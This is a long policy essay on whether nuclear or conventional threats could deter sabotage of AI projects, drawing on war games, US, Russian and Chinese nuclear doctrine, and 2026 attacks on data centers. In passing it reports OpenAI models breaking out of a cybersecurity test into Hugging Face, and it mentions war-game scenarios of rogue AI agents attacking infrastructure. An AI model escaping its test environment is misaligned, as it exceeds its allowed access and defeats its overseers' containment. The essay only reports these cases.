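On July 21, 2026, CSIS tested members of Congress against Red Kraken, an AI agent trained on Chinese military doctrine and more than 150 Chinese cyber operations. Defense One's *Lawmakers get taste of AI-enabled cyberattacks in China-Taiwan war game* reports that the scenario began with a Chinese military exercise around Taiwan in 2027. Participants had to consider whether moving American forces would deter China or make the crisis worse. But according to CSIS's *Red Kraken*, the scored part of the game was about defense. The lawmakers and the agent each divided a limited number of tokens among ten possible targets, from ports to AI systems that manage freight.

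The agent concentrated on West Coast ports, disrupting them for roughly three to five days, then moved on to logistics software that the lawmakers had left undefended. This is a small example of an attacker working around defenses. But the lawmakers' tokens bought only defense, so the exercise offers almost no evidence about whether they would have retaliated or whether a threat to do so would have changed the agent's plans.

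RAND's "Day After AGI" exercises deal more directly with the AI race. Participants play senior officials advising on a crisis, and someone plays the national security advisor. Girven, writing about the series, describes the policy field as "still largely speculative" and the exercises as a way to give it some structured feedback.

*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports on four runs of a scenario called Robot Insurgency, in which officials had to respond to a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents. The scenario complicates the question of whom to punish, because a threat to bomb or sanction a government cannot deter software that no government controls. CSIS recounts a real incident from July 2026 in which OpenAI models broke out of a cybersecurity test and into Hugging Face, an online platform for AI developers. If the victim had been a leading laboratory in a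 rival country, its government might have taken the accident for sabotage, and the surveys suggest that its public would have been quick to agree.

*Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes six runs of Two Moonshots, a scenario about a Chinese push to develop AGI and the one closest to the fears behind sabotage. Participants who believed that the first country to reach AGI would gain a major advantage wanted a more aggressive American response. They were reacting to a rival's progress, not an attack, so the exercise measures the temptation to interfere with a rival's project more than the will to retaliate for sabotage. The same belief would presumably make the loss of an American project harder to accept. A Chinese planner trying to predict Washington's response to sabotage would learn more from how many senior officials hold that belief than from any poll about power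 plants.

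## Would a nuclear threat be believed?

That planner could also read what the US government has published about when it would use nuclear weapons. Nuclear retaliation would hurt a saboteur more than any other response, which also makes it the hardest to believe. But in the earlier model, even a very unlikely nuclear response could deter. With the same invented figures, if the victim is 95 percent likely to identify the attacker, as after a missile strike, a chance of nuclear retaliation above about one in 1,600 is enough. If the victim is only 10 percent likely to identify the attacker, as with well-hidden hacking, the chance has to exceed about one in 170. A nuclear threat therefore fails mainly against a rival that dismisses it almost completely.

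### The wording of 2018

The Office of the Secretary of Defense's *Nuclear Posture Review* (2018), published during Donald Trump's first term, gives the fullest official account of when the United States might respond to a non-nuclear attack with nuclear weapons. It limits nuclear use to "extreme circumstances" in which the United States has to defend its own vital interests or those of its allies and partners. It adds that these circumstances "could include significant non-nuclear strategic attacks", a category that previous administrations' reviews had not named. Its examples are attacks on the civilian population or infrastructure of the United States, an ally or a partner, and attacks on nuclear forces, the systems that command them, or the sensors that would warn of an incoming strike.

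This commits the government to very little. It would "only consider" using nuclear weapons, the list of examples is explicitly incomplete, and on the next page the Pentagon insists on keeping "some ambiguity" about what would bring a nuclear response. The document does not define "significant" or "strategic", and it sets no threshold for deaths or financial losses.

Just before the central passage, the Office of the Secretary of Defense says potential enemies must understand that the United States can identify aggressors and hold them accountable, that it will "defeat" non-nuclear strategic attacks, and that any nuclear escalation will bring "unacceptable consequences". The harshest language concerns nuclear escalation. The promise to defeat non-nuclear attacks is closer to denial than to punishment, and it is of little use to a victim that discovers a ruined training run weeks later.

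The United States also promised not to use or threaten to use nuclear weapons against a country that has none and complies with the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. But it reserved the right to adjust this promise as technologies for non-nuclear strategic attack develop and spread. The promise never covered China and Russia, which have nuclear weapons, so the reservation matters more to a smaller country without them that has other strengths, such as unusually good hackers. Such a country could not retaliate with nuclear weapons of its own, but the prospect of worldwide outrage would still give an American president a reason to hold back.

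A draft of the review leaked in January 2018, and Defense News compared it with the final version. The draft mentioned giving the president more options to deter Russian attacks, including those on nuclear command systems and those "in space and cyber space". The Pentagon replaced that line with a general statement about flexibility, but kept a sentence elsewhere that lists cyber among the strategic threats the country must prepare for. The nonproliferation scholar Jeffrey Lewis, in *"WannaCry" About Trump's Nuclear Posture Review?*, thinks the cut hid the meaning without changing it. The published definition supports him because it identifies attacks by their targets and doesn't specify the weapon, so it covers hacking a power grid as well as bombing one.

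### What American policy is now

The 2018 list of examples is no longer the latest formal statement of American policy, although people still quote it as if it were. President Barack Obama's 2010 review used the phrase "extreme circumstances" without defining it. It also left a narrow range of cases in which nuclear weapons might deter a conventional, chemical or biological attack by a nuclear-armed state or a violator of the treaty. Obama's officials wanted to narrow that range further, and CyberScoop's *Experts push back on Trump administration's call to respond to cyberattacks* quotes their ultimate goal of making the deterrence of nuclear attack the "sole purpose" of the arsenal. They reserved the right to adjust the promise to non-nuclear states only because of biological weapons. In 2018 the Trump administration extended that reservation to every technology of strategic attack.

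President Joe Biden's 2022 review kept the sentence about extreme circumstances but dropped the examples. It stated that nuclear weapons had to deter nuclear attacks and also a "narrow range" of other high-consequence attacks with strategic effects. Biden's officials considered promising never to use nuclear weapons first, but decided against it partly because rivals were building non-nuclear weapons that could do strategic damage.

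No formal review has followed, but the Pentagon decided this year to conduct a less formal "nuclear strategy review", led by its policy chief, Elbridge Colby, according to the Arms Control Association's *Anticipating the Good, the Bad, and the Ugly* (2026). On August 5, Colby and Admiral Richard Correll, who heads US Strategic Command, previewed the results at a conference near Omaha. They confirmed that declaratory policy (what the government says about when it would use nuclear weapons) would stay the same, according to the Arms Control Association's *DOD Officials Preview U.S. Tactical Weapons Push* (2026). In early October, IBTimes UK's *Pentagon Moves to Give Trump More Nuclear Options* (2026) still described the review as unfinished.

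A foreign government reading stated U.S. policy in late 2026 would therefore find the "extreme circumstances" sentence without the 2018 examples. It should not infer much from their absence, because the president whose administration wrote them is back in office, and neither he nor Biden ever ruled out those cases.

### Would a disabled AI project qualify?

The 2018 wording is still the best test because it gives the most room to a government that wants to protect its AI industry with nuclear weapons. An attack that falls outside that wording is unlikely to fall within the vaguer versions. Whether sabotage fits the 2018 wording depends heavily on the saboteur's method.

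| Wording | Hidden corruption of a training run | Missile strike on a commercial data center | Sabotage that also cripples a power grid or nuclear command |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Vital interests" | Only if leaders think AI will decide the balance of power | Yes, on US soil | Yes |
| "Significant" and "strategic" | Doubtful | Doubtful for one site, likely for dozens | Yes |
| Civilian population or infrastructure | No deaths, and a model is hardly infrastructure | Yes | Yes, for the grid |
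| Nuclear forces, command or warning | No | No, unless the military depends on the site | Yes, for nuclear command |
| "Not limited to" these examples | The whole case rests on this | Not needed | Not needed |

Remarks by the officials who presented the review in 2018 make the first column look even weaker. Patrick Shanahan, then deputy defense secretary, spoke of "substantial impacts to our infrastructure or people". General Paul Selva, vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, gave as examples an attack that "kills a lot of people" or one that interrupts nuclear command and warning. A ruined training run does none of these things, though an American president could still call it extreme by arguing that the country had lost its lead in the technology that will decide everything else. But the president would have to persuade people of that after the attack, and the saboteur would have had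 no reason to expect that argument beforehand.

A missile strike would clearly hit infrastructure, since the US government has long counted information technology among the country's critical sectors. Whether it is strategic depends on its size. A strike that damaged one building and killed a dozen people would be an outrage, but hardly an attack of the kind Selva described. According to the model of physical strikes discussed earlier, though, an attacker would have to hit at least several dozen sites to delay a leading AI power for long. Missiles hitting that many places in the American interior would look much like the start of a general war. A defense official told reporters in 2018 that the government would consider whether an attack came with others or might be the prelude to an all-out assault. A physical attack large enough to cause a long delay is therefore also the kind most likely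 to meet the nuclear threshold.

The wording also covers allies and partners, which could include a data center in the Persian Gulf or a chip factory in Taiwan. It had a small test in March 2026, when Iran bombed Amazon data centers in American partner countries. The United States continued to fight Iran with conventional weapons.

A nuclear threat is most clearly believable against sabotage that spreads. A saboteur might cut a data center's electricity by blacking out a whole region, including its hospitals, or release malicious software that gets into military networks. The Pentagon buys computing from some of the same cloud companies that run the largest AI data centers, so even a careful attacker could not be sure what else was running in the building. The 2018 examples refer to attacks "on" infrastructure and nuclear command, and accidental spillover may not count as one, but a president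 would have no time to decide whether it did while missile-warning systems were failing.

Saboteurs also understand these distinctions, so if they take the threat seriously, they will avoid power grids and military systems and instead corrupt the AI program slowly and quietly. Lindsay and Gartzke describe this as the "design around" problem. Nuclear ambiguity would then make sabotage less deadly but would not reduce how often it happens.

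### The case for saying it aloud

Officials defended the 2018 wording as a clearer statement of an old policy. Greg Weaver, who helped write it for the Joint Staff, said it was meant to clarify what might count as extreme so that adversaries would not "cross that threshold unwittingly", according to Defense News. He said Obama's policy had ruled nothing out either. Selva said in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Nuclear Posture Review Calls for Changes to Nuclear Arsenal* (2018) that the idea was there in 2010, but "we just didn't say what we meant". Shanahan added that there was "no automaticity" in how the United States would respond.

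Defenders of the 2018 Nuclear Posture Review were mostly right that its policy was old. Lewis, one of the review's harshest critics, concedes that it kept Obama's basic formula and his promise to non-nuclear states. Their claim that the policy was clear is harder to accept, because two officials contradicted each other about it. Shortly before the review came out, Selva said it was "just fundamentally not true" that American forces would answer a cyberattack with nuclear weapons. Reporters then asked Robert Soofer, the Pentagon official responsible for nuclear policy, whether a "debilitating" cyberattack could trigger a nuclear response. He said it could in the right context, such as an attack that caused thousands of casualties in a city.

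The two men may have meant the same thing. Selva may have been denying that hacking by itself would bring a nuclear response, while Soofer was talking about mass death by any means. But a foreign intelligence officer who read both statements would have had to guess whether they agreed. Even the wording's own authors needed several attempts to explain how it applied to mass casualties in a city, so it offers very little guidance about sabotage of a data center.

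### The case against

George Perkovich of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace criticized the leaked draft in *Really?* (2018), two weeks before the final version appeared. He argues that Russia or China would presumably answer a nuclear strike with nuclear weapons, so the United States would lose far more than it could in any cyberattack. He imagines that Ukraine has nuclear weapons and that hackers have cut off electricity to the whole country for weeks. He thinks no sane adviser in Washington would recommend that Kyiv use those weapons on Russia. If he is right, a nuclear response would be even harder to justify when sabotage has only deprived a company of its latest AI model.

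NATO faced this problem for forty years. The United States promised to defend West Berlin at the risk of its own cities, though keeping that promise would have been irrational once an invasion had begun. The Soviet Union never invaded, which Schelling attributed to the risk of uncontrolled escalation. But a treaty, a garrison and decades of rehearsal backed the promise to Berlin. A nuclear threat over AI would be backed only by a phrase about extreme circumstances and the hope that a rival would assume it covered sabotage of AI.

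Perkovich's second argument is that the United States has the strongest conventional and cyber forces, so it gains by keeping conflicts below the nuclear level. Threatening nuclear retaliation for a cyberattack invites other states to lower their own nuclear thresholds. Thomas Countryman, a former State Department official, complained that the review never explained why America's other advantages were inadequate. Ernest Moniz, Obama's energy secretary, asked what would happen if Russia, China, India and Pakistan all adopted similar policies. Defense Secretary James Mattis argued in the preface that the Pentagon's approach raises the nuclear threshold by convincing enemies that even limited nuclear use would do them more harm than good. That explains why an enemy might hesitate to use nuclear weapons first, but leaves open whether the United States should threaten to do so.

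The third argument is legal. Perkovich finds it hard to imagine how starting a nuclear war over a cyberattack could be necessary or proportionate, as the law of armed conflict requires. The Office of the Secretary of Defense promises that any nuclear operation would follow that law. In 1996 the International Court of Justice advised that using nuclear weapons would generally be unlawful, but it could not decide whether this held in an extreme case of self-defense, with a state's survival at stake. A government that wanted to defend an AI project with nuclear weapons would have to argue that its survival depended on the project. Some people in the AI industry believe something close to that, but it would be a remarkable claim for a government's lawyers to make about a corporate asset.

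Lewis is more worried about the category of "extreme circumstances" itself. He compares it to a basket that officials will gradually fill as they speculate about new threats, until it includes quite ordinary circumstances. A president could extend the nuclear threat to AI projects with one sentence in a speech, without a treaty or a new weapon. That would make the threshold clearer, but it might also make the rest of the threat less credible. A rival that saw Washington do nothing after one project was sabotaged would have reason to doubt that it would retaliate for an attack on its power grids.

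Lewis also doubts that a president would follow through. If hackers disable the command system, the president may not know which weapons still work. If they try and fail, the United States has to decide whether to start a nuclear war over an attempt that killed nobody. The evidence about who did it may also be good but not conclusive. Sabotage of an AI project would not normally create the first problem, because it leaves the nuclear forces alone, but it would almost always create the other two. Kreps and Schneider's finding that Americans would reject a nuclear response to a cyberattack as excessive also supports this doubt.

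### Smaller weapons, more believable threats?

Colby, the official now in charge of American nuclear strategy, has raised the most telling doubts about existing nuclear threats. He told the Omaha conference that using the large strategic weapons might bring a catastrophe "way out of proportion to whatever we're fighting about", but that it was more plausible that political leaders would refuse to use them. In the model's terms, he thinks r is close to zero when the weapon is too large for the dispute, and he would like smaller weapons to raise it.

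According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. to Embrace Limited Nuclear War in New Guidance* (2026), Colby wants a strategy "rationally tied" to interests that are not always existential. *The Logic of America's Defense Strategy*, from the National Defense University Press, treats defending such interests against nuclear-armed powers as the central military problem of the time. The United States already has two types of tactical nuclear weapon, a gravity bomb and a low-yield submarine warhead of the kind the 2018 review called for. The Navy plans to add a nuclear cruise missile by 2032.

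A smaller threat is more believable but less frightening. Suppose a limited nuclear strike on a remote military base would inflict a loss of 2,000 on the saboteur instead of 100,000. In the starting case, where the victim has an even chance of identifying the attacker, the smaller strike would deter the saboteur only if it put the chance of retaliation above 6 percent, compared with about one in 800 for the larger attack. Smaller weapons therefore help only if a president is fifty times more likely to use them, which is hard to imagine in response to sabotage of an AI program.

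Limited nuclear strikes also let the other side choose how to respond. Supporters of a bigger arsenal argue that a state can credibly threaten limited nuclear use only if it would also win the larger exchange that might follow. Colby seems ready to give up on winning such an exchange with China. Since both countries have nuclear weapons, he said, neither can "absolutely dominate". If so, Beijing could answer a small nuclear strike with one of its own, and Washington would have to decide whether an AI project was worth another strike.

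None of these officials' reported remarks mention AI. Correll described the plan as a way to discourage adversaries from using nuclear weapons in a regional war. In testimony quoted in *Trump's Finger Gets Closer to Nuclear Button* (Klippenstein, 2026), Colby says the additional options are for "a nuclear contingency". Sabotage of a data center is not a nuclear contingency unless a state escalates it into one.

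### Two lessons from the same threat

Writers on AI deterrence have used this ambiguity for opposite purposes. Wildeford and Delaney use it against MAIM. They point out that in 2018 the United States declared that it might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with a nuclear strike. China would therefore risk nuclear war by hacking an American AI project, and risk it even more by firing a missile at a data center. It might decide to live with the danger of American superintelligence instead. They also sketch a strategy in which an American government that rejects MAIM commits in advance to "massive retaliation", hardens its AI projects and keeps their progress hard to judge. They call this strategy risky and do not say whether the retaliation would be nuclear.

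Hendrycks and Khoja argue in AI Frontiers that MAIM can deter without precise thresholds, as ambiguous nuclear threats do. They are answering critics who objected that the threat cannot guide anyone's behavior because nobody knows which AI developments would provoke sabotage. American generals have indicated that they would respond with nuclear force to a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure. No rival has wanted to find out exactly where that threshold is, and hackers have never taken down the American power grid.

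The power grid example is awkward for Hendrycks and Khoja's own theory. If vague nuclear threats keep hackers away from the grid, they may also protect data centers, which MAIM needs to be exposed to attack. Hendrycks and Khoja could answer that the nuclear threat applies only to very destructive attacks, while most of MAIM's ladder of sabotage is well below that level. This is probably correct, and it is the best reply to Wildeford and Delaney, whose argument depends on the words "sufficiently damaging". But it makes the power grid a poor guide to the sabotage MAIM relies on.

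Vagueness also does less harm to a nuclear threat than to a threat of sabotage, because even a very small chance of nuclear retaliation can deter. Sabotage is a milder penalty, so it has to be much more certain. If a racing state values its AI project at 300 and sees a 20 percent chance that rivals will sabotage it, it expects to lose only 60. Clear thresholds are one way to make the penalty more certain. MAIM's defenders can fairly say that the threat of sabotage becomes more credible as a project gets closer to superintelligence, but they would still need a better argument than the nuclear comparison to prove that vagueness does little harm.

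### Why the lights are still on

The claim about the power grid needs checking because people often treat the absence of an attack as proof that a threat worked. American threats over cyberattacks were vaguer than Hendrycks and Khoja suggest. According to Lewis, officials before 2018 hinted at a nuclear response mainly by saying that all options were on the table or declining to rule anything out. In 2018, General Selva denied the idea, while Soofer, a civilian, partly confirmed it.

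Comparing Ukraine with the United States offers some evidence that nuclear threats deter cyberattacks on power grids. In December 2015, Russian hackers cut off electricity to about 230,000 Ukrainians for up to six hours. Ukraine had no nuclear weapons and no ally pledged to defend it with them. But it was already fighting Russian-backed forces in its eastern provinces, so Moscow had a motive that it lacked against the United States. Most other countries without nuclear weapons or a nuclear-armed protector have also avoided such blackouts, which a nuclear threat can't explain.

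China or Russia would gain very little from a peacetime blackout in Chicago. It would expose the access that their hackers had spent years acquiring and might bring conventional retaliation. They have prepared for such an attack anyway. In 2024, American agencies reported that the Chinese state hackers known as Volt Typhoon had been inside the networks of critical infrastructure operators, in some cases for at least five years. The nuclear threat did not keep them out, though it may be one of several reasons why they have not used their access, or they may be saving it for a war over Taiwan.

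The fact that hackers have left the grid alone is weak evidence that the nuclear threat works. Suppose there was a 90 percent chance they would leave it alone without a nuclear threat, and a 99 percent chance if the threat worked. Someone who started with even odds that the threat works should now put the chance at about 52 percent.

The most important difference between AI sabotage and a blackout here is the motive. A state that fears a rival's lead in AI has a strong motive to attack in peacetime, because the lead is growing now. Hackers who left the grid alone because they had no motive to attack it would not have that reason to spare a training run.

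### Russia's thresholds and China's pledge

Russia has the most explicit nuclear thresholds of the three powers. In November 2024, President Vladimir Putin approved a revised doctrine that lists conditions under which Russia might use nuclear weapons. One is an attack on critical state or military sites that would disrupt the response of its nuclear forces. The doctrine does not specify the weapon, so a cyberattack could qualify. Another is conventional aggression against Russia or Belarus that poses a "critical threat" to their sovereignty or territory. The 2020 version had required a threat to the existence of the state. A third condition is reliable information about a mass launch of aircraft, missiles or drones crossing the Russian border.

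Russia's stated conditions for using nuclear weapons would give a Russian AI project little protection unless it was tied to the nuclear forces. Sabotage by hacking is not obviously "conventional aggression", and a delay in building better AI would be hard to describe as a threat to territory. "Sovereignty" is a broader term. If the Kremlin came to see AI as the basis of independence, it could claim that sabotage threatened Russia's sovereignty, but it has so far given foreign saboteurs no sign that it would.

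The doctrine was first tested on the day Russia published it, when Ukraine fired American-made ATACMS missiles into Russian territory. Moscow had warned against such strikes for months. Two days later, Russia responded by firing a new type of nuclear-capable missile without a nuclear warhead.

China has promised since its first nuclear test in 1964 never to use nuclear weapons first under any circumstances. If Beijing keeps its word, a foreign government could wreck every AI project in China without facing a nuclear response. Washington does not quite believe the pledge. The Pentagon's annual reports on the Chinese military have suggested that Beijing would probably consider a nuclear response if a non-nuclear attack threatened the survival of its nuclear forces or came close to the effects of a nuclear strike. Hacking an AI laboratory would fall far short of either condition.

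The pledge also affects the credibility of an American threat. If the United States answered Chinese sabotage with a nuclear weapon, it would be the first to use one, and China's policy would then allow China to reply from an arsenal that now exceeds 600 warheads. If a Chinese project were in the lead, as Stokes imagines, Beijing would have to protect it almost entirely through other domains, because it has publicly given up the nuclear threat.

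### Burning bombers

On June 1, 2025, Ukraine's security service attacked part of Russia's nuclear arsenal, launching drones from inside Russia at four air bases and hitting bombers built to carry nuclear weapons. One base was in Siberia, more than 4,000 kilometers from Ukraine. Ukraine said it had struck 41 aircraft. American officials estimated that it hit about 20 and destroyed perhaps 10, out of a long-range bomber fleet of more than a hundred. Russia had been using the bombers to fire conventional missiles at Ukrainian cities.

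Putin's doctrine was only half a year old, and a government looking for a pretext could have found one in it. The condition about disrupting the nuclear forces comes closest, but Russia's missile silos and submarines were untouched, so it could still retaliate for a nuclear attack as destructively as before. The condition about drones crossing the border did not strictly apply either, since the drones had taken off in Russia. The Kremlin did not press either argument. Putin told Trump by telephone that he would have to respond, and on June 6 Russia launched a large missile and drone attack on Kyiv and other cities, which its defense ministry described as a response to Ukrainian terrorism. Russia had been carrying out similar attacks for months, so even this one may have been mostly a continuation of that campaign.

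Vague wording proved as useful for doing nothing as for threatening. It meant Moscow never had to admit that Ukraine had crossed a threshold or that Russia had failed to enforce one. The American wording, "extreme circumstances," gives a president the same way out, because he decides which circumstances qualify. After an AI project failed, he would have a strong incentive to decide that the failure did not.

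The comparison somewhat understates the credibility of a nuclear threat. Russia had plenty of conventional missiles to respond with, and a nuclear strike on Ukraine might have brought NATO into the war and turned China and India against Moscow. Losing ten old bombers also did not change the balance of power, whereas losing a leading AI project might, if its builders are right about its importance. Still, the bombers were built to carry nuclear weapons, and Ukraine publicly claimed the attack. A saboteur who saw Russia hold back from a nuclear response would have difficulty believing that secretly hacking a company could start a nuclear war.

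Russia's nuclear threats have restrained NATO governments much more than they have restrained Ukraine. The United States and its allies kept their own troops out of Ukraine and for a long time limited the range of the weapons they sent, partly because they feared nuclear escalation. They had a great deal to lose, and their survival did not depend on the war. Ukraine, however, expected to lose its independence if it held back. A rival that sees an American AI project as an industrial competitor would be in the position of the NATO governments, and even a remote nuclear danger might make it hesitate to launch a missile strike. A rival that expects the project to end its independence would be in a position closer to Ukraine's.

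## Would conventional military retaliation be believed?

Russia responded to the loss of its bombers with conventional missiles, and a government that lost an AI project to sabotage would probably also prefer them to nuclear weapons. Conventional missiles can do serious damage without starting a nuclear war, although between nuclear powers they might lead to one. How credible a rival finds the threat of such a strike depends a good deal on what the victim would bomb.

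### Choosing a target

The most believable threat may be to retaliate in kind, against the same sort of target that the attacker hit. Destroying the attacker's data centers would slow the attacker down and recover part of the victim's lost lead, so a government might want to do it even if it cared nothing for its reputation. In the earlier example, the victim expected to lose 170 by retaliating and to gain 120, of which 40 came from weakening the attacker. If bombing the attacker's AI project raised that 40 to 100, the gains would total 180 and the victim would retaliate.

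Threatening the saboteur's AI project is again less effective when the saboteur is trailing, because it has less AI to lose. In the starting case, deterring hidden sabotage requires threatening a loss of more than 120, even if the victim is certain to retaliate. If the saboteur values its project at 80, a threat to the project would fail to deter hidden sabotage, though it would be just enough to deter the missile strike. One raid would also not restore the balance if the model of physical strikes is right about how many sites must be hit to cause a long delay.

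The victim could instead attack whoever carried out the sabotage. In June 1993 the United States fired 23 cruise missiles at the headquarters of Iraq's intelligence service, which it blamed for a plot to kill former president George H. W. Bush. In May 2019 Israel bombed a building in Gaza that it said Hamas hackers were using, after it had stopped their cyberattack. Such a strike has an obvious reason and may prevent further attacks. But Iraq and Hamas were weak, and Hamas was already exchanging fire with Israel that weekend. A well-known Chinese military hacking unit worked from an office tower in Shanghai. Bombing that city over a ruined training run would kill many people in response to an attack that had killed nobody, and few officials in Beijing would expect it.

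Warships and remote bases, such as China's artificial islands in the South China Sea, are easier to attack without killing civilians. But judging by the earlier model, the victim would gain little from attacking them except a reputation for retaliating.

Nuclear weapons do not rule out conventional strikes on a rival's territory. On May 7, 2025, two weeks after gunmen killed 26 people in Indian-held Kashmir, India fired missiles at nine sites in Pakistan and Pakistani-held Kashmir that it called militant camps. Pakistan denied involvement in the killings and hit back, and the two countries attacked each other's air bases before agreeing to a ceasefire on May 10. India struck a nuclear power despite its denial, so a victim of deniable sabotage could conceivably do the same. But the gunmen had murdered tourists, which infuriated Indians, and sabotage of an AI program might not provoke the same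 anger. India's retaliation for earlier attacks in 2016 and 2019 also had not prevented this one.

### Who can reach whom

The United States could hit AI sites in China, though with difficulty. In June 2025 its B-2 bombers flew from Missouri to Iran and back without landing, and its submarines and other aircraft carry long-range cruise missiles. China has much stronger air defenses than Iran had, and the United States has only about 20 B-2s. Since 2022 the Chinese government has also encouraged companies to build data centers in inland regions such as Guizhou, Gansu and Inner Mongolia. The war with Iran has used up American missiles that a campaign against those sites would need.

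China has no comparable way to bomb data centers in the continental United States. Its DF-26 missile can reach Guam. The Pentagon estimates that the newer DF-27 has a range of 5,000 to 8,000 kilometers, enough to reach Alaska, Hawaii and at most a corner of the mainland. Northern Virginia, which has the world's largest cluster of data centers, is about 11,000 kilometers from Beijing. China's intercontinental missiles could reach it, but Delaney notes that the United States apparently could not tell that they were carrying conventional warheads. An American president might therefore see a Chinese strike on a data center as the start of a nuclear war.

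Beijing already has reason not to fire missiles at American data centers, so they are fairly safe from that kind of attack. Washington needs its threats mainly to deter sabotage by hackers and insiders, and a threat to bomb is least believable as a response to that.

If a Chinese project were in the lead, as Stokes imagines, American bombers could attack it, and China could not respond in kind against the American mainland. But Chinese missiles can reach American bases in Japan and Guam, and warships across the western Pacific, and a government whose territory had just been attacked would probably fire some. Killing American airmen in Japan would be a much graver act than destroying a few buildings full of chips, and it could bring Japan into the war. Chinese retaliation is therefore quite believable, but Beijing would find it hard to keep small.

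Distance matters less if the attack is launched from inside the country, as Ukraine's drone attack on Russia was in June 2025, or if the data centers are built abroad.

### Amazon's data centers in the Gulf

In 2026, several governments openly attacked data centers for the first time. None of the sites belonged to a leading AI project, and all the attacks took place during wars that had started for other reasons.

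On March 1, the day after the United States and Israel began bombing Iran, Iranian drones damaged two Amazon data centers in the United Arab Emirates and one in Bahrain. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026) describes structural damage, lost power, and flooding from the fire-suppression systems. Iranian state media justified the attack on the Bahrain site by claiming that the site supported American military and intelligence operations. After months of trying to recover its customers' data, Amazon gave up in September on data stored only at two of the sites, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Ukraine’s Attacks on Russian Data Centers Lay Bare a Global Risk*, although most customers had resumed work elsewhere from backups.

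On March 11 a strike on Tehran hit a data center linked to Bank Sepah and interrupted Iranian soldiers' pay, as CSIS's *Data Is Now the Front Line of Warfare* recounts. The same day, a news outlet tied to Iran's Revolutionary Guards listed 29 technology sites in Bahrain, Israel, Qatar and the UAE that Iran planned to strike. The sites belonged to seven American companies, including Microsoft, Google and Nvidia. About a month later an attack damaged an Oracle data center in Dubai, and the Modern War Institute reports that Iran then declared 18 technology companies legitimate targets.

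The timing of the list suggests that Iran was threatening to retaliate in kind for the strike on the bank's data center. But Iran had started hitting data centers ten days earlier, in response to a general bombing campaign. It could not reach American cities, so it hit American property nearby. Iran needed only a day to retaliate, probably because it was already at war and had little to lose by adding Amazon to its targets. A state still at peace has to decide whether retaliating is worth starting a war.

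The strikes did not stop the American and Israeli campaign, but they seem to have had more effect on business. The Council on Foreign Relations notes that insurance for such sites has become more expensive, and that neither Amazon nor its competitors can promise customers that the attacks won't happen again.

### Data centers for data centers

Russia and Ukraine provided a much clearer case of retaliation in kind. In late September, Russian forces began attacking Ukrainian data centers, which Moscow said were supporting Ukraine's armed forces. A strike on September 23 cut off fixed-line internet for about 100,000 households in and around Kyiv. Three days later, another shut down a data center run by Cosmonova and interrupted several television channels, according to Meduza's *Russia keeps attacking Ukrainian data centers, calling it a ‘mandatory digital detox’* (2026). By October 8, Russia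 had damaged or destroyed data centers belonging to at least eight companies.

Ukraine responded by attacking Yandex, the internet company often called Russia's Google. According to Antoniuk (2026), in *Ukraine strikes third Yandex data center, disrupting digital services across Russia*, drones set fire to a data center at Sasovo, southeast of Moscow, on the night of October 7 and shut it down. On October 9 they disabled part of another in the Kaluga region, and that weekend they shut down a third in Vladimir. Within a week, drones had hit half of Yandex's six data centers in Russia. Russians had trouble ordering taxis, making payments and opening their email. The Sasovo and Vladimir sites reportedly housed all three supercomputers that Yandex uses to train AI models.

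President Volodymyr Zelensky described Ukraine's strikes on Yandex data centers as an answer to Russia's attacks, telling reporters, "We always respond in kind." But Benson (2026), in *Ukraine’s Strikes on Yandex Data Centers, Explained*, notes that Ukraine had spent months attacking infrastructure that Russia's largest businesses rely on, and that data centers were a new addition to this campaign. Ukraine might therefore have attacked Yandex eventually even if Russia had left Ukrainian data centers alone.

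The Russian attacks continued. On October 19 a ballistic missile destroyed the equipment at another Ukrainian data center, according to The New Voice of Ukraine's *Overnight Russian missile strike destroys major telecom data center* (2026). RT, a Russian state outlet, counted five data centers hit by Russian forces in October. That might be a slower pace than in late September, but the counts come from different sources and may not measure the same thing. On December 2, according to the Russian technology site CNews, drones struck a data center in Dnipro that Russia's Defense Ministry said was processing intelligence and satellite images.

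The retaliation probably failed in part because Russia could not have avoided much of it by sparing Ukrainian data centers. Ukraine was going to keep bombing Russian refineries and factories anyway, so Russia would have protected only a small part of its economy. An American threat to bomb Chinese AI projects is more useful than Ukraine's was because the two countries are at peace. If China left American projects alone, it could reasonably expect the United States not to bomb Chinese ones.

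The damage to Russia's AI industry was also smaller than it first looked. The Moscow Times' *Russia’s AI Ambitions Take a Hit With Ukrainian Data Center Strikes* (2026) reports that the sites hit in October accounted for roughly 11 percent of the country's data center capacity and that full repairs could take up to six months. Yandex permanently lost about 3 percent of the affected cloud data. But on October 26 the company announced that its three supercomputers were unharmed and that it had moved them to safer places, according to The Moscow Times' *Yandex Supercomputers Unscathed After Ukrainian Strikes, Company Says* (2026). Yandex has an interest in playing down its losses, and the machines were still offline at that point. If its account is accurate, the strikes wrecked the buildings but not the chips, which sanctions would have made very hard to replace. A government planning to retaliate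 in kind should expect to delay its rival by less than the visible damage suggests.

Yandex was also far behind the leading AI developers. The Council on Foreign Relations quotes an estimate from a Kremlin-aligned university that Russia is as much as three to five years behind the United States and China. Russia therefore had less reason to escalate than either country might have over a leading project. Even so, a state without nuclear weapons had openly bombed the main sites of Russia's AI industry, and Russia, a nuclear power, continued its conventional attacks.

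### Iran's threats against AI data centers

In mid-October, Iran's security chief warned that Iran would target data centers and the undersea cables connected to them if the fighting with the United States resumed. Mohsen Rezaei, the country's top national security official, made a more specific threat in a CNN interview broadcast on November 30 (Landymore, 2026, *Local Americans Beg Iran to Blow Up the Data Centers*). "This time we will also target artificial intelligence data centers," he said, predicting that the American capital market would collapse and that every family's investments would suffer.

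Iran has no leading AI project to protect. It is threatening data centers to prevent a conventional war, which reverses the usual question about AI sabotage. The March strikes make the threat believable because they showed that Iran can and will hit such targets. The predicted collapse is much less believable, because almost three-quarters of the world's advanced AI computing clusters were in the United States in May 2025, far beyond the range of Iran's missiles. A shock to the industry could still hurt investors, since America's biggest technology companies are spending about $670 billion on computing this year, or about 2 percent of the country's economic output, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2026).

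The United States had not restarted the war by December 5, but it is hard to give Rezaei much credit after only five days. The disruption of oil shipping and the shortage of munitions gave Washington better reasons to hold back. The October warning is also hard to assess because American leaders have said nothing to suggest that it changed their plans.

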